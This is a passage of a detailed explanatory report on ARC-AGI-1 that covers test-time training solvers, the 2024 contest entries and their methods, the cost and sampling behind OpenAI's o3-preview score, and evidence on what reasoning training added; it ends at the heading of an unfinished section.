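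Induction alone, with up to 20,000 programs per puzzle, scored 38.0% on the public evaluation set. Transduction with test-time training scored 43.0%, and the two combined scored 56.75%. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the demonstrations still got the test output wrong. The combined system used transduction only when no program fitted the demonstrations, so transduction could not correct these errors.

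Akyürek and colleagues then applied their own, more elaborate test-time training to Li's grid predictor, which scored 53.0%. Adding Li's program writer raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the average person's. (The paper's results table and the official leaderboard both list 62.8%.) With the new training, the grid predictor solved 73.5% of the puzzles that the program writer could solve, up from 42%. So part of the difference between the two approaches came from undertrained grid prediction rather than from the puzzles themselves.

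The joint system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize, about 15 points lower than on the public set. Greenblatt's method had not scored lower on the semi-private set. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles differ more from the training data. They also concede that Llama may have seen the public answers in pretraining, and the gap alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

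### The contest entries

These were the final standings on the private set:

| Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | None |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI won no prize because the rules required winners to publish their code, and the team declined. Li's solver did well on the public tasks but needed too much compute for the contest machine. A reduced version with a few hundred programs per puzzle and no test-time training scored 19%.

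**The ARChitects** used an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes how they cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, so that each cell had its own token and neighbouring digits could not merge into one. Their test-time training resembles the MIT version, but they find candidate answers and choose between them in new ways.

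The probability that a language model gives to a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Always choosing the most likely next token can miss the most likely grid, because the model can't undo an early mistake. The ARChitects therefore used a depth-first search. The program extends a partial grid by one token, multiplies in that token's probability, and abandons the branch if the product falls below a threshold. It then backs up and tries the next token. With a threshold of 9%, the search finds every grid to which the model gives a higher probability. There can be at most 11 of these, since the probabilities of all grids add up to 1. The search finds a correct 10-by-10 grid only if the model gives each cell a probability of at least about 97.6% on average.

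They ran this search on 16 versions of each puzzle, with different orientations, colours and orders of the examples. The search produced about nine candidates per puzzle, which included the right answer for 76.0% of the public evaluation tasks. Sampling four random grids from each version found the right answer slightly more often (77.3%), but took four times as long and produced nearly twice as many candidates to choose from.

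To choose, the program goes back to the same model. It transforms a candidate together with the puzzle, looks up how probable the model finds the candidate in that version, and multiplies the results:

> score(s) = p(φ₁(s) | φ₁(puzzle)) × p(φ₂(s) | φ₂(puzzle)) × … × p(φ₁₆(s) | φ₁₆(puzzle))

Here s is the candidate grid and each φ is one of the transformations. Suppose there are four versions of the puzzle. One candidate gets a probability of 0.6 in three of them and 0.01 in the fourth, and another gets 0.3 in all four. The first has the higher average, but the second wins because its product is 0.008 against 0.002. A correct answer should remain plausible however the puzzle is turned, but a wrong one may look good only when the model writes the cells in a particular order, and rotating the grid changes that order.

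There is a theorem behind the multiplication, from earlier work on combining models, which the team calls a product of experts. If a puzzle has one right answer s*, the error of a prediction can be measured as −log p(s*). Taking the geometric mean of the versions' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, gives

> error of the combination = average error of the versions + log Z

Z is the sum of the geometric means over all possible grids before rescaling. It is never more than 1, so log Z is zero or negative, and both fall as the versions disagree more. The combination is therefore at least as good as a version picked at random. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the combination beats the best version, and combining doesn't help when all the versions favour the same wrong grid. In practice, multiplying scored 71.6% on the public evaluation tasks, against 66.6% for averaging.

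Franzen and colleagues report the score as they added each part:

| Parts used | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + 16 transformed versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + product scoring | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training added 26 points to the larger model's score, and the steps after it added another 27. The full procedure costs about 2 cents per puzzle on a rented graphics card.

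The contest entry was a scaled-down version of this system. The ARChitects (2025) explain that it adapted one model to many puzzles at once, used a search threshold of 17% and scored candidates in only eight versions. These differences may explain part of the 18-point gap between 71.6% on the public tasks and 53.5% on the private ones, though the puzzles also differ. Another submission, trained for longer and on more data, including ARC-Heavy, scored 56.5%. That would have beaten MindsAI, but it came too late to count.

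MindsAI described its method the following year in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025). The team used LongT5, a Google model with a separate encoder that reads the whole puzzle before the model writes anything. In most language models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes an input grid without using the output that follows. LongT5 did substantially better than models of similar size that read in one direction, although the team could not tell whether the reading order or some other design difference was responsible. At test time the team updated all the weights, not a low-rank correction, and then voted over transformed versions of the puzzle.

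Cole and Osman's main model solved 5% of the private puzzles with a single direct prediction, 13% with voting, and 39% with voting and test-time training. Those runs had only two hours on a P100. A more heavily trained and optimised version produced the contest score, and they reported a best 2024 result of 58%.

Guillermo Barbadillo pieced the method together from interviews with MindsAI. In *Solution Summary*, written under the name ironbar, he reports that test-time training took one of his models from 11 to 33 solved puzzles out of 100. He used a model with only half a billion parameters, adapted a separate copy to each puzzle in about 300 steps, and then took a vote over 96 predictions. For the final score of 40, he combined this with Wind's hand-written solver from 2020, giving each method one of the two guesses.

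Barbadillo also trained the model to invent new input grids for a puzzle, because he thought this required the same understanding of the grids as solving it. In a trial without test-time training, this raised accuracy from 4.6% to 5.4%. His attempt to solve tasks by writing programs went badly. It took him about three weeks to code solutions to 285 training tasks, and the model he trained on them solved only 5% of the evaluation tasks, all similar to ones it had seen.

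His notes also show how the contest encouraged tuning to the private set. Kaggle gave each contestant 30 hours of graphics-processor time a week, but the three daily submissions amounted to 36 hours of computing every day. Contestants therefore had much more computing time for trying out ideas by submitting them than for testing them on the public puzzles, and Barbadillo used submissions this way.

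### Weight updates or training data?

All these solvers combined test-time training with a model that had already practised on ARC-like tasks, so their final scores don't show which mattered more. Li and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because they trained grid predictors on both of their synthetic sets and tested each with and without weight updates on the public evaluation tasks:

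| Synthetic training tasks | Frozen weights | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (ARC-Heavy) | 19.25% | 29.75% |
| 400,000 (mixed sources) | 29.1% | 39.25% |

Test-time training added about 10 points with either set, and the larger set added about 10 points with or without test-time training. This assumes that none of the four runs included the group's extra step, re-ranking answers across transformed puzzles. When that step was added, the larger set's scores were 35.25% with frozen weights and 43.0% with test-time training.

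MindsAI's results suggest that training on ARC-like tasks beforehand and test-time training also reinforce each other. The team trained a larger version of its model on about a tenth of the data. With frozen weights and voting, the larger model scored 18% and the main model 13%. With test-time training, the larger model scored 26% and the main model 39%. Cole and Osman conclude that heavy practice on ARC-like tasks is essential. They think it gives the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking them against every example, so that the short training at test time can focus on what is new. The larger model was also slower to train within the time limit, which must explain some of the reversal, though they doubt it explains all of it.

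The quality of the synthetic tasks seems to matter as well as their number. Barbadillo added Li's 400,000 tasks to his training data and saw no significant improvement on the public evaluation tasks or in the contest. He guessed that GPT-4's variations added little to the original tasks. But Akyürek and colleagues, using the same test-time training for both models, scored 53.0% starting from Li's model and 47.1% starting from their own. Barbadillo's model was a sixteenth of the size, so it may have been too small to benefit.

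In a second experiment, Akyürek and colleagues tried test-time training without preliminary fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly verbal reasoning tasks. They gave the model ten examples of each task and used no rotations or colour swaps. Its average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, which is evidence that weight updates can help without preliminary fine-tuning. The gain was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-1, where a model without that fine-tuning starts from zero and the transformations multiply the training examples.

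Another possible source of the gains is the public evaluation set. Contestants were free to train on it, and Barbadillo's 1,420 training tasks included all 800 public ones. This can't have given him the answers to private puzzles, but it would have helped with private puzzles that used similar ideas. Franzen and colleagues call this conceptual leakage. To avoid it, they fine-tuned their published model only on RE-ARC, which contains new examples of the training tasks but no new rules. Test-time training still raised their score by 26 points. The public answers could have been in their base model's pretraining data, but that can't explain the rises on the unpublished private set, from 11 to 33 for Barbadillo and from 13% to 39% for MindsAI.

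The weight updates therefore accounted for a large share of the performance, but it is less clear that they taught the models new rules. Cole and Osman propose that the updates may move the model away from a wrong reading of the puzzle, or may make it more reliable at applying a rule it already has, so that it stops getting a cell or two wrong. The second mechanism could have a large effect under all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each cell of a 10-by-10 grid right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole grid right 13% of the time. At 99.5% per cell, that rises to 61%. One of Barbadillo's frozen models got 69% of cells right but under 5% of grids, which is consistent with both mechanisms.

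### The organisers' verdict

ARC Prize announced the results in early December 2024. The best private score had risen from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, more than in the previous four years combined, but was still almost 30 points short of the grand prize threshold. The organisers declared the benchmark undefeated after five months, despite a million-dollar prize fund, and took this as strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist.

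The contest's tight limits on computing make its results weak evidence for such a broad claim. But the organisers could also cite their public leaderboard, which allowed about a thousand times as much computing and whose best score, Berman's 53.6%, was no higher. Barbadillo thought test-time training might eventually win the prize if someone generated enough synthetic tasks to cover the space of possible puzzles densely. This did not interest him, because it would reveal nothing about how to reach general intelligence. In a later review, *State of the art*, he still called test-time training arguably the biggest discovery of the 2024 contest.

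The organisers also stated that no transduction method using static inference, with frozen weights and no search, had scored above 11%. Barbadillo's 11% before test-time training fits this claim, as does MindsAI's best score from a single prediction by a frozen model, which was 10%. But the reduced grid predictor that Li and colleagues entered scored 18% on the private set without any weight updates, and so did MindsAI's larger model when it voted over transformed puzzles. Li's model did a very small search, keeping three partial answers open as it wrote, and voting is arguably more than static inference too. The 11% figure may therefore hold if both methods are excluded. If either counts as static inference, the ceiling was at least 18%, still less than half of what MindsAI's main model scored once its weights could change.

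## The o3 result of December 2024 and its cost

On 20 December 2024, two weeks after the organisers had declared ARC-AGI-1 undefeated, OpenAI announced o3-preview, a reasoning model that scored 87.5% on the semi-private set. Its training data included 300 of the 400 public training tasks. ARC Prize ran the test and presented the results at an OpenAI event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its senior vice-president for research, Mark Chen. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different model that uses less computing per answer, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

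### The scores

OpenAI chose two levels of compute for the test. At the lower level, o3-preview produced six samples (independent runs) per puzzle, and at the higher level 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| Set | Tasks | Samples per task | Tokens in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 100 | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
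| Semi-private | 100 | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

A score on 100 tasks can have a decimal because some puzzles have more than one test input, as Melanie Mitchell explained the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*

The best earlier score on the semi-private set was Berman's 53.6%, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt had scored 5%. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, between GPT-4o and o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published in September, reports semi-private scores of 9.5% for o1-mini and 18% for o1-preview. o1-preview took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 minutes for GPT-4o. On the day of the o3 announcement, Mike Knoop published a list of scores that also included 32% for the full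 o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 pro, the most expensive version. The list mixes semi-private and public scores (its 21% for o1-preview is the public score), so these figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

Chollet contrasted o3-preview's score with the four years it took to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. That comparison makes the jump look more sudden than it was. If Knoop's figure is about right, o1 pro had already come close to the best purpose-built solvers, and the low-compute o3-preview run scored about 26 points higher than o1 pro.

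The scores are fairly uncertain because the set has only 100 puzzles. The standard error of a score p on n puzzles is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 4.3 points for the 75.7% and 3.3 points for the 87.5%. The low-compute score is well above Berman's, but the high-compute score is less than one standard error above the 85% threshold, which isn't enough to establish that o3-preview would stay above 85% on a fresh set. The public score is more precise, with a standard error of 1.4 points, but the answers to those puzzles had been online since 2019. There is no strong sign that o3-preview relied on them. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) treat a gap of more than 10 points between the two sets as overfitting, and o3-preview's gaps were 7 and 4 points.

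### Six samples against 1,024

The token counts show what the extra compute was for. On the semi-private set,

> 33.5 million tokens ÷ (100 tasks × 6 samples) ≈ 56,000 tokens per sample
>
> 5.7 billion tokens ÷ (100 tasks × 1,024 samples) ≈ 56,000 tokens per sample

The high-compute run made about 170 times as many attempts at each puzzle as the low-compute run, and its attempts were no longer on average. It took only about ten times as long, 13.8 minutes per puzzle against 1.3, presumably because independent attempts can run in parallel.

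The public set does not fit this pattern. The same division gives about 46,000 tokens per sample for its low-compute run and 23,000 for its high-compute run. ARC Prize does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have stopped some of the public runs early, or one of the published counts may be wrong.

The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points between 6 samples and 1,024, a span of 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average. The gain has a standard error of at least 3 points, so the average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 2 points per doubling. Greenblatt had gained about 3 points per doubling with GPT-4o, but at much lower scores, where more puzzles remained to be solved. With 170 times the compute, o3-preview solved about half of the puzzles it had missed with six samples. Nobody published a score for any number of samples in between, so most of the gain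 could have come from the first few dozen samples.

ARC Prize did not publish the rule for turning the 1,024 samples into an answer. Mitchell understood it to be majority voting, which selects the grid that appears most often. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, came to the same view in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He noted that OpenAI's charts for o1 included scores from a majority vote over 64 samples, and that o1 pro reportedly picks the most common of several parallel answers. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and the voting account still needs checking with OpenAI.

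Voting makes different demands on a model from the program check that Greenblatt used. A program that fails on the demonstration pairs can be thrown out, so one correct program among thousands may be enough. With voting, the right grid has to be more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose that o3-preview writes the right grid in 30% of its samples and one tempting wrong grid in 20%, while the other half of its answers are all different. With six samples, the right grid wins outright only about half the time. With 1,024 samples, it gets about 307 votes to 205 and practically always wins. If the percentages are the other way round, more samples make the wrong answer more certain. (A second guess helps, because the right grid then only has to come in the top two.)

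If OpenAI did use voting, o3-preview must have been unreliable on many of the puzzles it solved only in the high-compute run. If it had been right in 80% of its samples, six samples would nearly always have been enough. OpenAI's use of 1,024 samples doesn't show that 100 would have been too few, since no one reported a test with that number. A commenter in *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that it does, and that the right answer could not have been the most common one even among 100 samples.

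Chollet guessed instead that o3-preview searches through possible chains of thought, perhaps as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves, with a second model judging which chains are promising. Lambert thought the cost had misled people. About $5,000 per puzzle at $60 per million tokens implies some 80 million tokens per answer, which is impossible for a single chain of thought, but split among 1,024 chains it comes to a length that an ordinary language model can write in one go. The equal sample lengths on the semi-private set support Lambert, at least on the point that the extra compute went into repeating the same procedure. They don't rule out a judging model that picked the final answer. Whether there was a judge matters for what more compute could do, because a good judge, unlike a vote, can choose a right answer that turns up only rarely.

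### Why the published costs differ

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it never had a price. The dollar figures are token counts multiplied by the price of some other OpenAI model, and ARC Prize has changed the model twice. The first figures match the price of o1. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. For the same runs on the semi-private set, this gives:

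| Price taken from | Per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Most of the quoted figures come from one of these rows. The headline of Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* uses the o1-pro price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next benchmark, gives $200 and $20,000. The $200 figure also uses the o1-pro price, but the $20,000 figure does not match the token count at any of the three prices.

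ARC Prize did not at first publish the cost of the high-compute runs, but it did state that they used roughly 172 times as much compute as the low-compute runs. Others estimated the cost by multiplying the low-compute cost by 172. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, got $346,000 for the 100 semi-private puzzles, close to what the token count implies. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, got about $1.15 million for the public set. This is about twice as high as it should be, because the high-compute public run used only 86 times as many tokens as the low-compute one.

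ARC Prize's current table also appears to include an outdated cost. It lists the low-compute run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, and the same kind of run on the semi-private set at $26 per puzzle, even though the public run used fewer tokens per puzzle. The $66,772 matches 111 million tokens at $600 per million, so ARC Prize probably missed this row when it switched to the o3-pro price. At that price, $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. The original figure, which Willison recorded on the day of the announcement, was $6,677.

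Whether the 75.7% score was within the public leaderboard's spending limit depends on which price is used. The limit was $10,000 for all 500 semi-private and public puzzles together. At the o1 price, the two low-compute runs cost $8,689, and ARC Prize gave o3-preview first place. The same tokens would have cost about $11,600 at the o3-pro price and $87,000 at the o1-pro price.

OpenAI's own spending on the computing is unknown, but at any of the three prices o3-preview cost more than a person. ARC Prize reported paying people about $5 per puzzle. Even the lowest estimate for the low-compute run is four times that, and the high-compute run cost hundreds or thousands of times as much. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared about $3,000 for o3-preview with $3 for an untrained person.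 If the cost of a given level of performance fell about fourfold each year, as Ord assumed from past trends, a thousandfold fall would take five years.

The cost fell much faster. By March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% for 17 cents. Gemini 3 Flash's score is nearly 3 points below o3-preview's best, but it costs far less than a person. The survey attributes the 390-fold drop in cost between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro mainly to running fewer samples in parallel. But o3-preview lost 12 points when it ran fewer samples, so GPT-5.2 Pro must also have been right more often per sample.

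### Why o3-preview did not win the Grand Prize

The $600,000 Grand Prize required a score of 85% on the private set, which o3-preview never attempted. The contest banned internet access, which ruled out o3-preview and every other model that runs only on a company's servers. Winners also had to publish their code, and the contest had already closed on 10 November.

Even the low-compute run was far beyond what the contest's hardware could handle. To finish it within the 12-hour limit, the single P100 processor would have had to produce about 775 tokens a second. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a contest entry could use about $10 of computing. At that rate, all 17,789 entries in the 2024 contest together used at most $178,000 of computing, less than half of what o3-preview's high-compute run on 100 puzzles would have cost at o3-pro prices.

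ARC Prize reported alongside the o3 scores that a large ensemble of the cheap contest entries could reach 81% on the private set. Chollet took this, together with o3-preview's score, as a sign that the benchmark was saturating. The news article *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* misreported the ensemble result as many separate entries scoring above 81%, when the best single entry in the contest scored 55.5%.

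The ensemble's 81% makes o3-preview's scores less surprising, because it suggests that most puzzles of this kind could be solved by some specialised method running on one old graphics card. But entrants could tune those methods to the private set through repeated submissions, while o3-preview was one model working from a simple prompt on puzzles that had never been published. The scores also come from different sets of puzzles, so they can't be used to rank the ensemble against o3-preview.

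### The puzzles it still missed

The high-compute run solved all but 34 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize described those 34 as straightforward for people and published o3-preview's attempts so that others could study them. One of the failed puzzles shows coloured rectangles and single blue squares. According to Willison, the solution is to draw lines between the blue squares and turn any rectangle they cross blue.

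Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had tested earlier language models on the puzzles, looked for a pattern in the failures. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, he sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3-preview did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3-preview's limit was perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model's score can jump once it can handle puzzles of that size. Size hardly affects people's success. o3-preview beat the average crowd worker on small puzzles but did worse on the largest.

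In several failures, o3-preview's answer seemed to be based on the right idea but left out a row or had the wrong grid size. A vote over 1,024 samples should remove most such slips if they fall in different places each time. If OpenAI used voting, either the same slip kept appearing on these puzzles or a completely correct grid was very rare.

Bober-Irizar also ran a small experiment to separate size from difficulty. He took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on the first try and doubled every row and column, which makes the grids four times as large but leaves the rule much the same. The model then solved only 8. Some drop was likely anyway, because o1-mini does not solve the same puzzles every time. When he had earlier retested 57 puzzles that it had solved for ARC Prize, it solved only these 39 again. But the drop was about a third in that retest, compared with four-fifths after he enlarged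 the grids. He had no access to o3-preview and could not afford o1, so the experiment shows the effect only for a small model.

He concluded that the benchmark had understated how well earlier models could reason and might now be overstating how much better o3-preview was. He seems right about the size of the jump. If models steadily got better at handling long grids, their scores would rise suddenly once they could handle puzzles of typical size, even if their reasoning had improved only modestly. The score is still real, since o3-preview had to find an answer to each puzzle it solved.

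### Breakthrough or brute force?

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and a qualitative change from earlier language models. He had long argued that these models fetch a stored program and apply it, and he now wrote that o3-preview could also recombine stored knowledge into a new program for a new puzzle. He did not think it was artificial general intelligence. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to do far worse on the next benchmark. He proposed that general intelligence will have been reached when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

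This was a considerable change from September, when ARC Prize described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning and predicted that similar systems would struggle with puzzles that require entirely new reasoning. Lambert thought the simplest explanation of o3 was that it used the same architecture and training method as o1 on a larger scale. If so, Chollet changed his assessment because of the score, not because he had discovered a new kind of mechanism. He acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3-preview worked.

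Many sceptics objected to how much computing o3 used. Mitchell wrote on social media that solving the puzzles by "brute force" defeats their purpose. She later withdrew the term, because a trained model generates the chains of thought and does not try possibilities blindly. She still held that a solver shouldn't need over a thousand attempts, and that 100 test puzzles were too few for strong conclusions.

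Pfister and Jud, of Lab42, the Swiss institute that had hosted the 2022 and 2023 contests, made the most developed version of the objection. They argue that every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has the same structure: a solver must find the right combination of a small set of basic operations, and can test each combination on the demonstration pairs before answering. They call this massive trialling, and say most problems in life don't allow it. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink. They attribute o3-preview's score to knowledge and computing power, not intelligence. They would prefer a benchmark that puts a system into several unfamiliar simulated worlds, such as one where it must use a robot to build housing for astronauts on Mars.

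Their account of the benchmark is convincing, and Wind's 2020 solver is a good example of what they describe, but the account fits o3-preview less well. o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, which is hardly massive trialling. A single sample of 56,000 tokens leaves room to try and reject many rules, but o3-preview had to do this in words. As Chollet pointed out, it could not run its natural-language programs on the demonstration pairs to check whether they worked.

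A comparison with Greenblatt's method also weakens the claim that o3-preview succeeded by brute force. His method used about 1.2 million tokens per puzzle to score 43% on the semi-private set, while o3-preview's low-compute run scored 75.7% with about 335,000. Knoop and Chollet estimated that his method would need roughly 60 billion tokens per puzzle to reach 85%, and o3-preview passed that score with 57 million. Each token probably took more computing for o3-preview than for GPT-4o, the model Greenblatt used, but that is unlikely to account for a thousandfold difference.

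Ord objected to the comparison with o1. The o3 chart had a logarithmic cost axis, which makes exponentially rising costs look like steady progress, and it included no cost at which both o1 and o3-preview had been tested. Even o3-preview's low-compute run used more than ten times as much computing as o1 at its low setting. Ord therefore regarded the chart as only weak evidence that o3-preview was the better model, though it seemed to lie on a better trend. In April 2025, after ARC Prize had adopted the o1-pro price, Ord (2025) wrote that o3-preview was barely above the o1 trend. ARC Prize has since cut that price by almost nine-tenths, so this later argument no longer holds. The objection to the chart still stands, because nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the two models at equal cost.

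Ord also calculated that in the high-compute run, o3 generated about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He said his ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called the result a very impressive leap but cautioned that too little was known about how o1 and o3 work. Mitchell most wanted to know whether o3-preview had used the kind of abstraction the puzzles were meant to measure. She proposed testing this by giving such systems variations of puzzles they had solved and tasks that use the same concepts in settings other than grids.

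## What raised the score: reasoning training, ARC data or compute

GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set, and o3-preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle. Between the two models, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to train its models to reason at length, added 300 ARC tasks to the training data, and let the model write far more text about each puzzle. It may also have switched to a stronger base model (the language model before reasoning training). Only OpenAI could have tested these changes one at a time, and it has not published such a test. Everyone else has to compare models that differ in several ways at once.

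### Two accounts of how o3-preview worked

Writing for ARC Prize, Chollet guessed that o3-preview searches through possible chains of thought, each in effect a new program for the puzzle that lists the steps of a solution in plain words. In his account, the search tries many partial chains, continues from those that a second model rates as promising, and backs out of the rest. Chollet thought this explained how one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens.

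He saw two weaknesses in such a system. Its plans are in words, so they have to be judged by a model instead of checked exactly, and the model may misjudge them on unfamiliar puzzles. He also believed the system depended on chains of thought written or labelled by human experts, so it could not teach itself the way AlphaZero learned board games.

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler account. He described the o-series models as "just" language models trained with reinforcement learning, and attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of that training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. In this training, a model writes many chains of thought for a problem whose answer a computer can check. The training then makes the steps in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. If two chains out of 16 reach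 the right answer, and both stopped halfway to check an intermediate result, the model becomes slightly more likely to check its work, even though nobody has shown it how.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example of what such training can produce. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI built a special version of o1 that wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. A procedure designed by engineers grouped these programs by their outputs, ranked the groups and chose 50 programs to submit. The system scored 213 points, while 50 random choices would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave the same problems to an o3 model, which wrote 1,024 programs per problem. OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing, and they scored 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The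 o3 model had also learned to check itself by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one.

This supports OpenAI's account, because further training replaced an elaborate selection procedure. But it is only indirect evidence about the puzzles. A rule for choosing 50 submissions can't be used to choose two guesses. o3 also checked its programs by running them, and Chollet assumed that o3-preview could not check its plans for the grids this way.

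The accounts also overlap. A chain of thought that tests a rule, rejects it because it fails on the second demonstration pair and then tests another is already a kind of search. The remaining disagreement is over whether anything outside the chain, such as a judging model, guided o3-preview towards its answers.

The two accounts predict different effects from extra compute. With a judge, the model can select a right answer that few chains reach, if the judge recognises it. To show the limits of a judge, a commenter on *o3* gave the example of two chains whose true quality is 99.6 and 99.4 out of 100. A judge with an error of about 0.5 can't tell them apart, but one with an error of 0.05 can, so a better judge can make use of more chains. Without a judge, extra samples only make the vote more reliable, and most of the ability has to come from each single chain. In that case, a model with similar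 training should do well on the puzzles with one chain and at low cost.

ARC Prize changed its view of how OpenAI's reasoning models worked. In September 2024 it guessed that o1 searched or backtracked over its reasoning as it answered. By January 2025 it listed o1 as using no search and o3-preview as using both search and sampling. In June, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* added that OpenAI had told the testers to set a number of samples for o3-preview, separately from the usual reasoning effort setting. It also acknowledged that outsiders can't be sure which techniques each company uses.

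OpenAI did not say how it combined the samples, whether it used a judge or which base model it used. Lambert, writing for Interconnects, suspected that the base model was two to five times as large as o1's, partly because o3-preview cost so much. But the first published costs were o3-preview's token counts multiplied by o1's price, so they are not evidence of the model's size.

### What reasoning training added

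The best evidence on reasoning training without search comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that published the weights of two reasoning models in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For R1, it also used chains of thought that people had labelled. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares both with o1 at its three effort settings, on the semi-private set:

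| Model | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

The scores of R1-Zero and R1 differ by about two puzzles, which could easily be chance. Human-labelled chains therefore made little or no difference on ARC-AGI-1, contrary to what Chollet had supposed about o3-preview. ARC Prize concluded that they are unnecessary in fields where a computer can check the answers. It also predicted that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat the benchmark without them, which is a large extrapolation from its score of 14%.

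The table also weakens the case that search explains o1's performance. R1 writes a single chain, yet it came within five points of o1 at low effort while using slightly fewer tokens. A model can evidently reach this level without a judge or a tree of thoughts, but the table doesn't show whether one could also reach 75% without them.

Reasoning training may not account for all of the lead that DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 had over GPT-4o. In ARC Prize's comparison, the two models scored about three times GPT-4o's 5%, but both were built on DeepSeek V3, which could be a better base model than GPT-4o. ARC Prize gave no ARC-AGI-1 score for V3, so its comparison can't show how much the training added. It gave a V3 score only for AIME, a mathematics contest, where V3 scored about 40%, R1-Zero 71% and R1 76%.

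Base models differ a lot on these puzzles. When ARC Prize gave several models the same prompt in September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such reasoning training, scored 14% on the semi-private set. That matched R1-Zero's score and was four points below o1-preview's. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, Claude and o1-preview were nearly tied. At that point, someone judging by these puzzles alone could reasonably have doubted that reasoning training helped much.

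By June 2025 that doubt was hard to sustain. ARC Prize listed Grok 3, a large model from Elon Musk's xAI, at 5.5% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4%. Neither was run as a reasoning model, and both scored about the same as GPT-4o, which had come out a year earlier. Grok 3 Mini, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% at its low setting. It cost 0.99 cents per puzzle, against 0.93 cents for Grok 3, so it solved three times as many puzzles for about the same money. The two models differ in more than their training, but Grok 3 Mini's smaller size should have been a handicap.

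The o1 rows in the table show why the effects of training and compute are hard to separate. All three rows are for the same model, which scored 14.5 points higher when it wrote three times as much. Reasoning training lets a model use a long chain of thought, and how much the model gains depends on how long the chain is. The 30-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 at high effort therefore comes from training and compute together.

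### The 300 ARC tasks

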